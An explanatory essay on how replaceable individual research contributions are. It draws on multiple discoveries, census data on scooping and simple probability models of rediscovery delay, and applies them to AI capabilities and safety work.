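# How replaceable are individual contributions to AI capabilities and AI safety?

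## What does it mean for a research contribution to be replaceable?

A research contribution is replaceable to the extent that other people would soon have made it if its author had done something else. Sociologists and historians of science have argued about this for well over a century, mostly using cases in which several people made the same discovery. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question matters to people deciding whether to join a company, publish a method or fund a project, because they want to know how much their choice changes what the field learns, and when.

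Calculus and information theory are near opposite ends of the range of replaceability. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently worked out calculus in the late seventeenth century. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory, the mathematics of how much data a channel can carry, in a 1948 paper. In *Leading The Parade*, John Wentworth (2024) uses the two cases to distinguish being first from making a difference. The person at the head of a marching band looks like its leader, but the band will probably keep to its route if that person wanders down a side street. Newton was in that position, because Leibniz also worked out calculus. Shannon probably was not, and Wentworth guesses that without him the world would have waited decades for someone else to do the same work.

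Wentworth prefers to ask "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?" rather than the usual yes-or-no question of whether it was "counterfactual", because nearly every discovery would have been made eventually. Wentworth points out that ten years may sound small but might be close to the most anyone has advanced a discovery, though Wentworth had never seen anybody check this across a wide range of cases.

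### Delay, multiples and singletons

The number of years in Wentworth's question is the *counterfactual delay* $T' - T$, where $T$ is the year a result appeared and $T'$ is the year it would have appeared if its discoverer had not produced it.

How replaceable a contribution is depends on who is assumed to be missing. Without Newton, Leibniz would still have developed calculus, so the delay would have been close to zero. Without both, the delay would have depended on whether a third mathematician was close to the idea. Wentworth thinks one was, because it would be surprising if the only two people close to the idea had both reached it. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only two cases. Few people in the seventeenth century could have invented calculus, and two successes are compatible with a wait of ten or twenty years for a third.

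A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently, though not necessarily at the same time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) also counted cases in which a scientist rediscovered what someone unknown to them had found years before. He estimated that thousands of multiples were on record. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) conclude in *Is Science Inevitable?*, based on over 40 million journal articles, that breakthroughs emerge as multiples.

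A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group ever made. Singletons are hard to interpret because anyone who was six months behind reads the published answer and moves on to something else, leaving no trace in the record. In a 1961 paper, excerpted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton even proposed that all discoveries, including the apparent singletons, are "in principle multiples". The fact that a discovery is a singleton therefore doesn't show whether it would have come slightly later or much later without the person or group who made it.

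The *rediscovery rate* determines how replaceable a contribution is. It is the chance per year (or per month, in a fast field) that someone else finds a result that is still missing. A higher rate means a shorter expected delay. Nobody can directly observe the rate for a result that has already been found.

### How well does the Shannon example hold up?

Wentworth's case for Shannon rests on the fact that nobody made significant progress towards the core ideas for about twenty years after Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley laid the foundations. Wentworth also knows of no simultaneous discovery, sees no new tool, data or demand that opened up the problem in the 1940s, and thinks the step from Hartley to Shannon was large.

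The late 1940s were more crowded than this suggests. The result of Shannon's that communications engineers know best is the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel,

$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right),$$

where $W$ is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, $P$ the power of the signal, $N$ the power of the noise, and $C$ the greatest number of bits per second that can get through reliably. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, went through the other derivations of 1948 and found a whole group of them, by Norbert Wiener, William Tuller, Jacques Laplume, C. W. Earp, André Clavier and Stanford Goldman.

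All of these except Wiener's used roughly the same argument. Suppose a signal can swing between $-A$ and $+A$ volts and the receiver can read a voltage to within $\pm\Delta$. The receiver can then tell apart $1 + A/\Delta$ levels, so each pulse carries $\log_2(1 + A/\Delta)$ bits. Rioul and Magossi show by a more careful calculation that this formula, which looks like a rough version of Shannon's, coincides with it. Tuller reported that he had just completed the basic work when he first heard of Shannon's, in the spring of 1946. Earp dated a first draft to October 1946.

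Some of these claims to independence are weak. Goldman first learned of the equation from Tuller, and according to I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, some of the rival results were inaccurate and others took their inspiration from Shannon's earlier work. Wiener is the strong case. Wiener used probabilities and entropy, as Shannon did, and calculated how much a received signal reveals about the one sent. Bruen (2021), in *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications*, repeats the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's remark that both men arrived independently in 1948 at the entropy formula itself,

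$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

which measures the average information in a message whose possible values have probabilities $p_i$. Ludwig Boltzmann had written down essentially the same expression decades earlier, for the physics of gases.

Shannon was replaceable as the source of the capacity formula, which would have appeared at about the same time without him. Nobody else had the coding theorem, which proves that at any rate below capacity some code makes errors as rare as one likes, or the general picture of source, channel and destination that surrounds it. Rioul and Magossi quote two information theorists on whether the times were ripe. Robert McEliece held that they were not ripe for Shannon, while Lars Lundheim called the formula a concept "whose time had come". Both can be right, because McEliece was talking about the whole theory and Lundheim about one equation.

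Wentworth's estimate of decades may still be correct for the coding theorem, but the twenty quiet years support it less than they seemed to. Several people then published on the subject within a couple of years of each other, which suggests that something had changed, perhaps the wartime work on noise and filtering. Anyone estimating a delay has to first specify exactly which result they mean.

### What a delay leaves out

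Without Shannon, engineers would still have had the capacity formula in 1948 from Wiener or Tuller, but they might have gone a long time without knowing what clever coding could achieve. Wiener's definition of information did not come from a precise communication problem, and level-counting arguments like Tuller's did not show that coding could overcome noise. Shannon proved that every channel has a limit, without showing how to reach it. This gave engineers a target, which they came close to 43 years later with the turbo codes of 1991.

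The same holds for calculus, where the delay was close to zero. Students today mostly write derivatives in Leibniz's notation, $dy/dx$, and without him they would presumably use another. A second discoverer may differ from the first in how they frame a result, whether they publish it, and what they use it for. The order of arrival can matter more with technologies, because people build up experience with whichever design came first and later find it hard to switch.

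Delaying one result may not delay the whole field by the same amount. If researchers would have been stuck on some other problem in the meantime, getting a result two years late might set the field back by only two months. The *pass-through* is the field's delay divided by the result's delay, here one twelfth.

### Results, people and organisations

So far this section has considered whether a result is replaceable. The answer can be different for a person in a job or for a whole organisation.

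The standard example for jobs comes from MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). Sophie, an imaginary charity doctor, saves ten lives a week. If she had declined the post, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. The replacement would have started at once, so the example involves no delay, only a difference in how well each candidate does the work.

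A scientist can be hard to replace even when each of their results is easy to replace. If a chemist makes ten discoveries, and a different colleague would have made each one within a year or two, it takes ten people to replace the chemist. Merton had this in mind when he wrote that a scientific genius is "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists".

An organisation can be replaceable even when one of its researchers is not. Admirers study Bell Labs' management in the hope of copying its success, but Wentworth objects that most of the lab's accomplishments do not look very counterfactual. Information theory may be an exception, but the lab deserves credit for it only if something about the place made Shannon's work possible, and he might have done the same work at a university. Conversely, a company may be able to replace any one of its staff within weeks, even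 though nobody else would fund what the company does.

### Fame, credit and blame

Leibniz owes much of his reputation to calculus, which Newton also discovered. Wentworth thinks this is normal, and that for most major discoveries there is strong evidence that someone else would have made them soon afterwards. Either someone else had the result earlier or at the same time, or the discovery closely followed a new instrument or body of data that made it possible. The first discoverer gets the credit whether the lead is a day or thirty years, so fame is weak evidence of how long the delay would otherwise have been. Wentworth proposed making a long table of discoveries with a rough delay for each (months, years or decades), and tried using GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as a shortcut. It rated nearly every discovery as likely to have happened soon anyway, usually with the same generic argument,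 which shows how easy it is to make any discovery sound inevitable.

Whether to credit researchers by how much later their results would have come without them depends on what the credit is for. Someone who studies history to learn what speeds up science has good reason to give less credit to people who were a few weeks ahead of many others, but someone who wants to reward good work may not, since researchers often can't know that they have a rival.

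Pure counterfactual accounting also gives odd totals. Removing Newton alone changes almost nothing, and the same is true of Leibniz, so each gets almost no credit for calculus even though the two of them certainly discovered it. The *Shapley value*, game theory's standard fix, averages what each contributor adds on arrival over every order in which they could have arrived. Whichever of Newton and Leibniz comes first adds all of calculus and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. If $n$ people could each have made the discovery alone, each gets $1/n$. Blame works the same way. If three companies would each have taken the same dangerous step, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing, but the Shapley value still assigns each a third of the responsibility. The result depends on who is counted as a contributor, so calculating it requires knowing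 who else was close to doing the same thing.

Philosophers and career advisers disagree about how far the argument that someone else would have done the job anyway excuses a person who does harmful work. MacAskill argues that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company to give away the salary need not make anybody worse off, because another engineer would have taken the post and caused similar emissions. He does not extend this to "reprehensible" work such as contract killing. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), gave up its earlier use of the argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It pointed out that on most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

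It also apologised for having suggested at times that a person's direct impact in a job typically counts for almost nothing. An employer who loses the best candidate may leave the post empty. The next candidate may be much worse, and if not hired can do something useful elsewhere. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms hire everyone who is good enough, so taking a job there displaces nobody. MacAskill roughly estimated that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway, but half of a large benefit, or of a large harm, is still large. This seems right, and it applies to research posts at least as much as to medical ones, because often few people can do a particular piece of research.

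### The same questions in AI

*Capabilities research* helps AI systems do more, or do the same things more efficiently. *Alignment and safety research* tries to make them act as intended and to detect when they don't. One project can do both. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful. *Capability spillover* is the extent to which safety work also improves capabilities.

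A *frontier lab*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Training these models takes a great deal of *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. Compute is expensive, which limits who can replace whom. A university group may understand a method perfectly but be unable to afford to repeat it. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. Others can then build on these models without paying to train them again.

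AI groups also watch and copy one another, so the *matching lag*, the time one group takes to match another's advance, can differ from the counterfactual delay, though the two are easy to confuse. A rival that catches up in three months using the published method might have needed three years without it, or might have been about to publish the same thing.

Someone considering a job at a frontier lab can easily be replaceable in one sense but not in another. The lab may fill the post within a month, and rivals may match its releases within the year, but a particular safety result may not be found for a long time if this person does not pursue it. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours gives the recommendation "it's complicated". It says that such a role is the best use of a career for some people, but that some of the roles may be extremely harmful.

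## How often do separate researchers make the same discovery?

Scholars have kept lists of multiples for over a century. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published nearly 150 cases in 1922. Merton worked from 264 in a 1961 paper. The psychologist Dean Simonton eventually collected 1,434, which took a decade of searching by hand, according to Li and colleagues. Besides calculus, the standard examples include natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray).

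Many readers of these lists concluded that a discovery becomes more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people care about the problem. Merton pointed out that this idea is itself a multiple discovery. Thomas Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein had all reached it, and Merton complained that people kept rediscovering it without developing it further.

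### Are singletons multiples that someone cut short?

Even 1,434 multiples are very few beside the millions of published results with only one known discoverer. Merton nevertheless treated multiples as the norm and called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He argued that publication had stopped everyone else who was close to the same discovery.

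Merton could not observe most of the people who stopped, so he argued from how scientists behave. Scientists hide their early results, publish too soon to stake a claim, and fight over who was first. They would have little reason to do so unless they thought somebody else was about to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

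Scientists may overestimate their risk of being *scooped*, meaning that another team publishes the same result first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) asked 822 structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, how likely they were to be scooped while a finished paper of theirs was waiting to appear. The average guess was 27%, while the true figure in their field was about 3%.

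Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, is better evidence for Merton's view. He left many of his discoveries unpublished, so other researchers couldn't read them and abandon their own work, and others did later make the same discoveries. But Cavendish is only one case, and he worked on gases and electricity, which interested many other people. His case can't show whether someone else would have made a discovery in a subject that nobody else was studying.

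Merton's hypothesis is also hard to disprove. If a second person makes the discovery, it counts as a multiple, and if nobody does, a supporter can say that others would have made it had the first discoverer not published. Testing the hypothesis requires knowing how many people were working on a problem and how many of them would have solved it.

### What the lists leave out

Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because nobody who compiled one also counted the discoveries that only one researcher made. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea. The compilers also drew mostly on famous discoveries, because historians have studied those carefully enough to find the runners-up.

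Merton saw part of this problem. He admitted that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He therefore warned that if a funder pays only one group to work on each problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery that looked inevitable when ten groups were pursuing it may not happen for a long time.

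He also denied that the second discoverer is superfluous. Some published discoveries go unnoticed until someone makes them again, so repeated discovery gives an idea more chances to be noticed. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, but it had little effect until botanists reported similar results in 1900.

A more basic objection is that the discoveries grouped together on the lists are often not the same. Historians have argued most about the conservation of energy. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, examined twelve people who had each grasped a large part of it in the decades before 1850. He found that they had started from problems in different areas, such as engines, physiology and the philosophy of nature, and had said different things. Physicists could see one law in all of them only in hindsight. In the 1970s another historian, Yehuda Elkana,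 questioned whether this was a simultaneous discovery at all, since the supposed co-discoverers were answering different questions with concepts that were still vague.

In 1983, the economist Don Patinkin suggested a stricter test, under which a person counts as a discoverer only if the idea was the *central message* of their work and not a passing remark. He applied it to the claim that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had independently arrived at John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment, and concluded that they had not.

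Whether two researchers made the same discovery depends on how broadly one describes it. Crediting information theory to both Shannon and Wiener in 1948 is correct for the capacity formula but misleading for the coding theorem. Some discoveries count as the same even when described very narrowly. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, a particular sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Because both men wrote down the same unusual fractions, it is difficult to argue that they found different things.

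### Could chance explain the multiples?

In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled scientists as a thousand blindfolded men who each reach into a tree and grab one of a thousand apples at random. The apples are undiscovered ideas. Some will end up with one hand on them, some with several, and some with none.

If each apple gets $\mu$ hands on average, the proportion with exactly $k$ hands is close to the *Poisson distribution*,

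$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

Price's tree has as many men as apples, so $\mu = 1$. The proportion of apples that nobody touches is therefore $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The table compares the model with Merton's 264 cases, grouped by the number of people who made each discovery.

| Number of discoverers | Ideas out of 1,000, with $\mu = 1$ | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | outside the list |
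| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model fits well for discoveries made independently two, three or four times. Simonton took it up in the late 1970s and used it to argue that the spirit of the times isn't needed to explain multiple discoveries, because people who pick problems more or less at random will sometimes pick the same one.

The top row counts against the view that discoveries are inevitable. In Price's model, as many ideas go unfound as have exactly one discoverer. Nearly every idea would be found only if $\mu$ were much higher. With $\mu = 5$, fewer than 1% of ideas go unfound, but discoveries with five discoverers should be about twice as common as discoveries with two, whereas Merton's list contains 179 pairs and six quintuplets.

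Merton's reply is that real scientists hear about each other's work. Once two of five scientists have published a discovery, the other three learn of it and stop pursuing it, so the list could still consist mostly of pairs even if $\mu = 5$. Simulations partly support him, because versions of the model with and without communication between scientists produce the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds.

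We can learn little about the top two rows from the list of multiples. If we added 10,000 obscure ideas to Price's tree, each with an average of 0.01 people looking for it, about 99 would become singletons and 9,900 would go unfound, but on average they would add only half a multiple. The list would hardly change, while the number of undiscovered ideas would rise from 368 to more than 10,000.

### A few ideas have many discoverers

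The model does worst in the bottom row of the table, where it predicts less than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but Merton counted eleven. Li and colleagues also found far more large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts in each of four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 multiple breakthroughs that they identified themselves.

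The most natural explanation is that some ideas attract many more people than others. Price's model gives every idea the same chance of being discovered, but scientists can see which ideas look ready to be discovered. If twenty ideas in a thousand had an average of six discoverers each, they would produce about eleven cases with six or more. A long tail could also arise because scientists copy each other's choice of problem, and the shape of the curve alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

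Li and colleagues go on to argue that breakthroughs in general are multiples and therefore inevitable. This part of their argument is much weaker, because of how they identified multiples in the modern literature. They started with the *disruption index*, which sorts later papers by what they cite:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but not the work it built on. The team took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and looked for groups that shared the same most-cited reference. They treated the papers in each group as discoveries of the same thing, reasoning that each had displaced the same older work.

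Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are a fair example, since both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper and independently proved that no general procedure can decide whether a statement of logic is valid. But the method doesn't require siblings to be independent, or even to appear at about the same time. A paper can share its most-cited reference with one that its author read ten years earlier. The team's other example is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed in 1953. But James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence before they built their model, and the papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*. In the caption to their main figure, the team even writes that multiple discoveries "are not independent".

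The method also doesn't establish that siblings are the same discovery. The main evidence is that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. But there are only 292 labels, some as broad as "Molecular Biology", and we should expect papers to build mostly on work in their own field.

The numbers aren't clear evidence that discoveries are inevitable either. If each of the 624 multiple breakthroughs is a group of two or three papers, together they cover 10 to 15% of the 12,564 breakthroughs, and most breakthroughs have no matching paper.

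Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the disruption index also misses real multiples. When one co-discoverer's paper cites the other's, the citing paper's score falls sharply, because the index treats every later paper that cites both as citing a paper along with its reference. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and independently François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how particles can have mass. Higgs cited the other two, which lowered his paper's score from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper scores only 0.15, so a cut-off of 0.2 would exclude both. It would also exclude the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That paper scores 0.03, even though it is among the ten breakthroughs that scientists most often nominated in a survey Li and colleagues use.

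Kim and colleagues tried a different way of finding multiples. They placed each paper in a mathematical space according to which later papers built on it, so that two papers lie close together if later researchers use them in the same way. In the journals of the American Physical Society, they found 18,417 pairs of close neighbours from the same year. They then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations.

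Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries by the team's definition. Only 34 were independent, meaning that the paper acknowledged similar work by someone else. One group, for example, reported recently learning of similar work by a team in another laboratory. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, so these cases don't show whether the authors were replaceable.

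Of the papers they checked, 43% were independent multiples. The search began with the pairs most likely to be duplicates, so this is not the rate for important physics. It does show that the method is good at finding independent multiples, though roughly half of what it finds will be one team publishing twice.

### Attempts at a census

Measuring the rate requires counting the duplicates among all the results in a field, or a fair sample of them. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came close to this in the spring of 1966, when he surveyed 1,947 university mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Clancy reports that 63% said someone had scooped them at least once in their career, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Asked about their current project, 1.2% said someone had already scooped them.

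Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles this figure to get a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is closer to the 63% than it looks, because a scientist who takes on forty projects in a career, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being beaten to a result at least once. Scientists may misremember, though, or count a rival paper as the same result when it only overlaps with theirs.

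Hill and Stein used database records rather than memory to identify simultaneous discoveries. Journals require structural biologists to deposit each new protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If team B deposits its structure while team A's is still hidden, B cannot have copied A. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public.

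In one race, two teams made essentially the same discovery, the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team in Irvine, California, deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited its own a week later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team but published two months after it. The Leiden team wrote that the position and orientation of the two proteins were essentially identical in both structures.

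Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of the field's 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Clancy cites an earlier version of the study, which found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.

These figures leave out many near-duplicates. Teams usually deposit a structure one to two years after collecting the data, and the 5% excludes teams that were still analysing their data when a rival's structure came out. It also excludes teams that heard about a rival and never started. The 5% is therefore the share of projects where a replacement was at most a few months away.

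In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) used vocabulary to study ideas that are less clear-cut than a protein. They looked for technical words that evolutionary medicine papers introduced between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers kept using. Such a word usually means that somebody has brought in a concept from another field. By Clancy's count, there were 3,488 new words, and 197 of them (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

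Some of those pairs must be one author publishing twice, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more accurate. Painter and colleagues checked citations and shared authors in a smaller group of 22 simultaneous papers and judged 19 to be independent. Both sets of authors could still have attended the same conference talk. Two researchers who borrow the same word may also use it in quite different ways.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation in business, looked for *paper twins*, pairs of papers that report the same discovery. If later authors repeatedly cite two papers together in the same parentheses, they probably regard them as sources for a single finding. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, and many had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The number of pairs is less than 0.04% of the number of papers, but Clancy warns against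 treating this as the rate of simultaneous discovery. The method works only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full, and nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers qualify. If only one in a hundred did, the rate would be close to 4%.

US patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open an *interference* to decide who had been first. It issued 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides this by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%, even if we assume every decision involved a real duplicate.

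### Why the rates differ so much

The highest and lowest figures for patents come from the same office and differ by a factor of 700. The rate of interferences, which are proceedings to decide who invented something first, suggests that 0.02% of inventions have a second inventor. But in a sample of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% when rejecting someone else's application as not new.

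| Evidence | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | A scientist says someone has beaten them to their current result | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Hill and Stein | Two teams deposit similar proteins before either structure is public | 5% of projects, 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduce the same lasting technical word in the same year | 5.6% of words |
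| Bikard's paper twins | Later authors keep citing two papers side by side | under 0.04% of all PubMed papers |
| Patent interferences | The patent office rules on which of two applicants invented first | 0.02% of patents |
| Patent rejections | An examiner cites an earlier patent against a later application | 14% of patents |

Much of the gap comes from how similar the inventions must be to count. An interference requires two people to claim substantially the same invention, whereas an examiner can reject an application because one of its claims overlaps with an older patent. The applicant can often rewrite that claim and continue with the application. Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents blocked a later application outright. Some of those later applicants had probably seen the original and were trying to patent a variation, so they weren't independent inventors.

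The measured rate also depends on how far apart two discoveries can be and still count as simultaneous. That window is a few months for the protein races, a calendar year for the new words, and about a decade for the patent rejections. The protein rate would certainly be higher if Hill and Stein could see every team that was two years behind. Turning such a rate into an expected delay is a separate problem.

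The measured rate is also lower when the loser of a race leaves no trace, or leaves one that the count misses. A structural biologist who loses, however, has already deposited the structure, so it stays on record even if the paper never appears. In most other races, the loser may drop the project. Bikard's method also misses a loser who publishes but attracts few citations, and an inventor who finds the idea already in the patent records has no reason to apply.

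Fields differ in how narrowly they define their problems. A protein has one structure, and researchers find it by X-ray crystallography 91% of the time. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several researchers may study how a minimum wage affects employment but use such different data and methods that none of them scoops the others. We should expect more exact duplicates in structural biology than in most other fields, but they are fairly rare even there.

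For an ordinary academic result, then, the chance that another team is about to finish the same thing is roughly 2 to 5%, far below what the famous lists suggest. In Price's model with $\mu = 1$, 42% of the ideas anyone finds are found more than once. Lowering this to 3% requires a $\mu$ of about 0.06, which leaves 94% of the available ideas unfound in the period the census covers. The exact number shouldn't be taken seriously, since the model assumes all ideas are equally attractive. But if duplicates are rare because few people are looking for each result, there must also be many results that nobody is looking for.

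### Important results attract more teams

How often researchers duplicate a result varies widely around the average, and the results people care about are rarely average. Scientists choose problems partly by how valuable the answer seems, so results that look valuable in advance should attract more researchers.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this on proteins. They estimated each protein's *potential* by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discussed it. If they had used actual citations, they could not have told whether scientists raced to study a protein because it was important or whether the race itself led to more citations.

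Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th. Teams also finished the high-potential proteins more than two months faster and did lower-quality work on them, as one would expect if they thought they had rivals. In a survey experiment across several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how promising a project sounded. Researchers expected more competition for the promising projects, so the pattern probably extends beyond proteins.

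Other evidence also suggests that researchers are more likely to duplicate important discoveries. Clancy notes that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, more highly cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had scooped them, even after accounting for how many papers they had published. Valuable patents block later applications more often than worthless ones, but they also attract more imitators.

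It is less clear how much competition rises with a discovery's potential. A 60% increase is substantial, but still only about one in ten high-potential proteins is in a race. Clancy points to a much larger difference at the very top, where the most popular group of similar proteins has almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Many of those submissions will be follow-up work by people who had read the first paper, so the count overstates how many teams were trying to be first. The long tail in the lists of multiples suggests that a few problems attract a very large number of researchers, but nobody has measured how many independent teams were close behind on a representative set of major breakthroughs.

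Clancy concludes that the main course of science and technology is robust, but its details are not. If a random paper were erased, quite possibly nobody would write it again for decades, but if a major result that everybody was hoping for were erased, someone else would probably supply it. This seems right, if incomplete, and it explains how Merton's long lists and the low census figures can both be accurate, since the lists cover major results and a census counts mostly minor ones.

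However, the gradient depends on how important a result looks beforehand, which can differ greatly from how important it turns out to be. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that looked unpromising at the time but turned out to matter a great deal. If the one person working on such an idea gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries.

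## How is a rate of duplication turned into an expected delay?

Suppose a researcher drops a project that would have succeeded, and each year there is the same chance $r$ that somebody else finds the result. The chance that it is still missing after one year is $1-r$, after two years $(1-r)^2$, and after $t$ years

$$P(\text{still missing}) = (1-r)^t.$$

The mean wait comes from adding these chances up. The world certainly waits during the first year, waits during the second with probability $1-r$, during the third with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on, which gives

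$$1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{r}.$$

Clancy used this reasoning to turn the census figures into delays. In the census, 2 to 3% of academic results had a rival close behind. If that means a dropped result has a 2 to 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, 54 to 67% of dropped results would still be missing after 20 years. For important results Clancy tried 10% a year, which would leave only 12% missing. The estimate depends heavily on the rate, and nobody has measured the 10%.

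| Yearly rediscovery rate | Mean wait | Even odds of rediscovery by | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | year 69 | 82% |
| 2% | 50 years | year 34 | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | year 23 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | year 7 | 12% |

The mean delay is longer than the even-odds point because a few results stay missing for a very long time. A constant rate also implies that a result missing for 20 years has the same expected remaining wait as one that went missing yesterday, which is hard to believe of most research problems.

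### A percentage needs a time period

The formula requires a chance of duplication per year, but the census figures are chances per project or per race. Clancy assumed that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the 2 to 3% chance applies to each two-year period, and 74 to 82% of results are still missing after 20 years.

The protein data, by contrast, shorten the estimated delay. Hill and Stein measured a 3% risk of being scooped, but only over the two to six months in which a finished structure stays confidential. A 3% risk over four months is almost 9% a year, so the mean wait is about 11 years, not the 33 years that a 3% yearly risk would give. The mean wait is 6 years if the window is two months and 17 years if it is six.

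In general, if $N$ results each stay hidden for $w$ years and rivals independently finish $d$ of them in that time, the yearly rate is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{d}{Nw}.$$

This correction is easy to forget, but it matters more than most of the subtler ones below. It assumes that rivals arrive at a steady pace. Teams working on the same protein may well have started together, when the experiment first became feasible. In that case, the 9% rate applies only to a busy year or two and drops afterwards.

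### How much do several rivals shorten the wait?

If $n$ groups are looking for a result and each has a chance $r$ of finding it in a given year, they all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^n \approx nr$$

when $nr$ is small, so the mean wait is about $1/(nr)$. Five groups with a 2% chance each should take about ten years, compared with fifty for one group.

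The expected delay depends on whether someone is looking back at a discovery or deciding whether to attempt one. Suppose four groups each have a 5% chance per year of getting a result, and a fifth, equally good group gets it first. Without the fifth group, the world would have waited about $1/(4 \times 0.05) = 5$ years longer. But a researcher deciding whether to start that fifth group should expect to bring the result forward by only about one year, because five groups need about four years on average and four groups need about five. The one-year figure also follows from the new group's one in five chance of coming first, which would save five years on average.

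Dividing by $n$ assumes that the groups are independent. The blog post *What makes a scientific fact ripe for discovery* points out that two closely related approaches will probably succeed or fail together. If all four groups rely on one method, and there is an even chance that it can't work and the field will need 50 years to find another, the expected wait is 27.5 years instead of 5. Dividing by $n$ therefore underestimates the wait when the estimate is made in advance. The problem is smaller in hindsight, because if the group that found the result used the same method as its rivals, its success proves that the method works, and the rivals were about five years away.

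### Mixing fast and slow ideas

Suppose half of all ideas have a rediscovery rate of 10% and half have a rate of 1%. The average rate is 5.5%, which suggests a mean wait of 18 years. The true mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{0.10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{0.01} = 55 \text{ years}.$$

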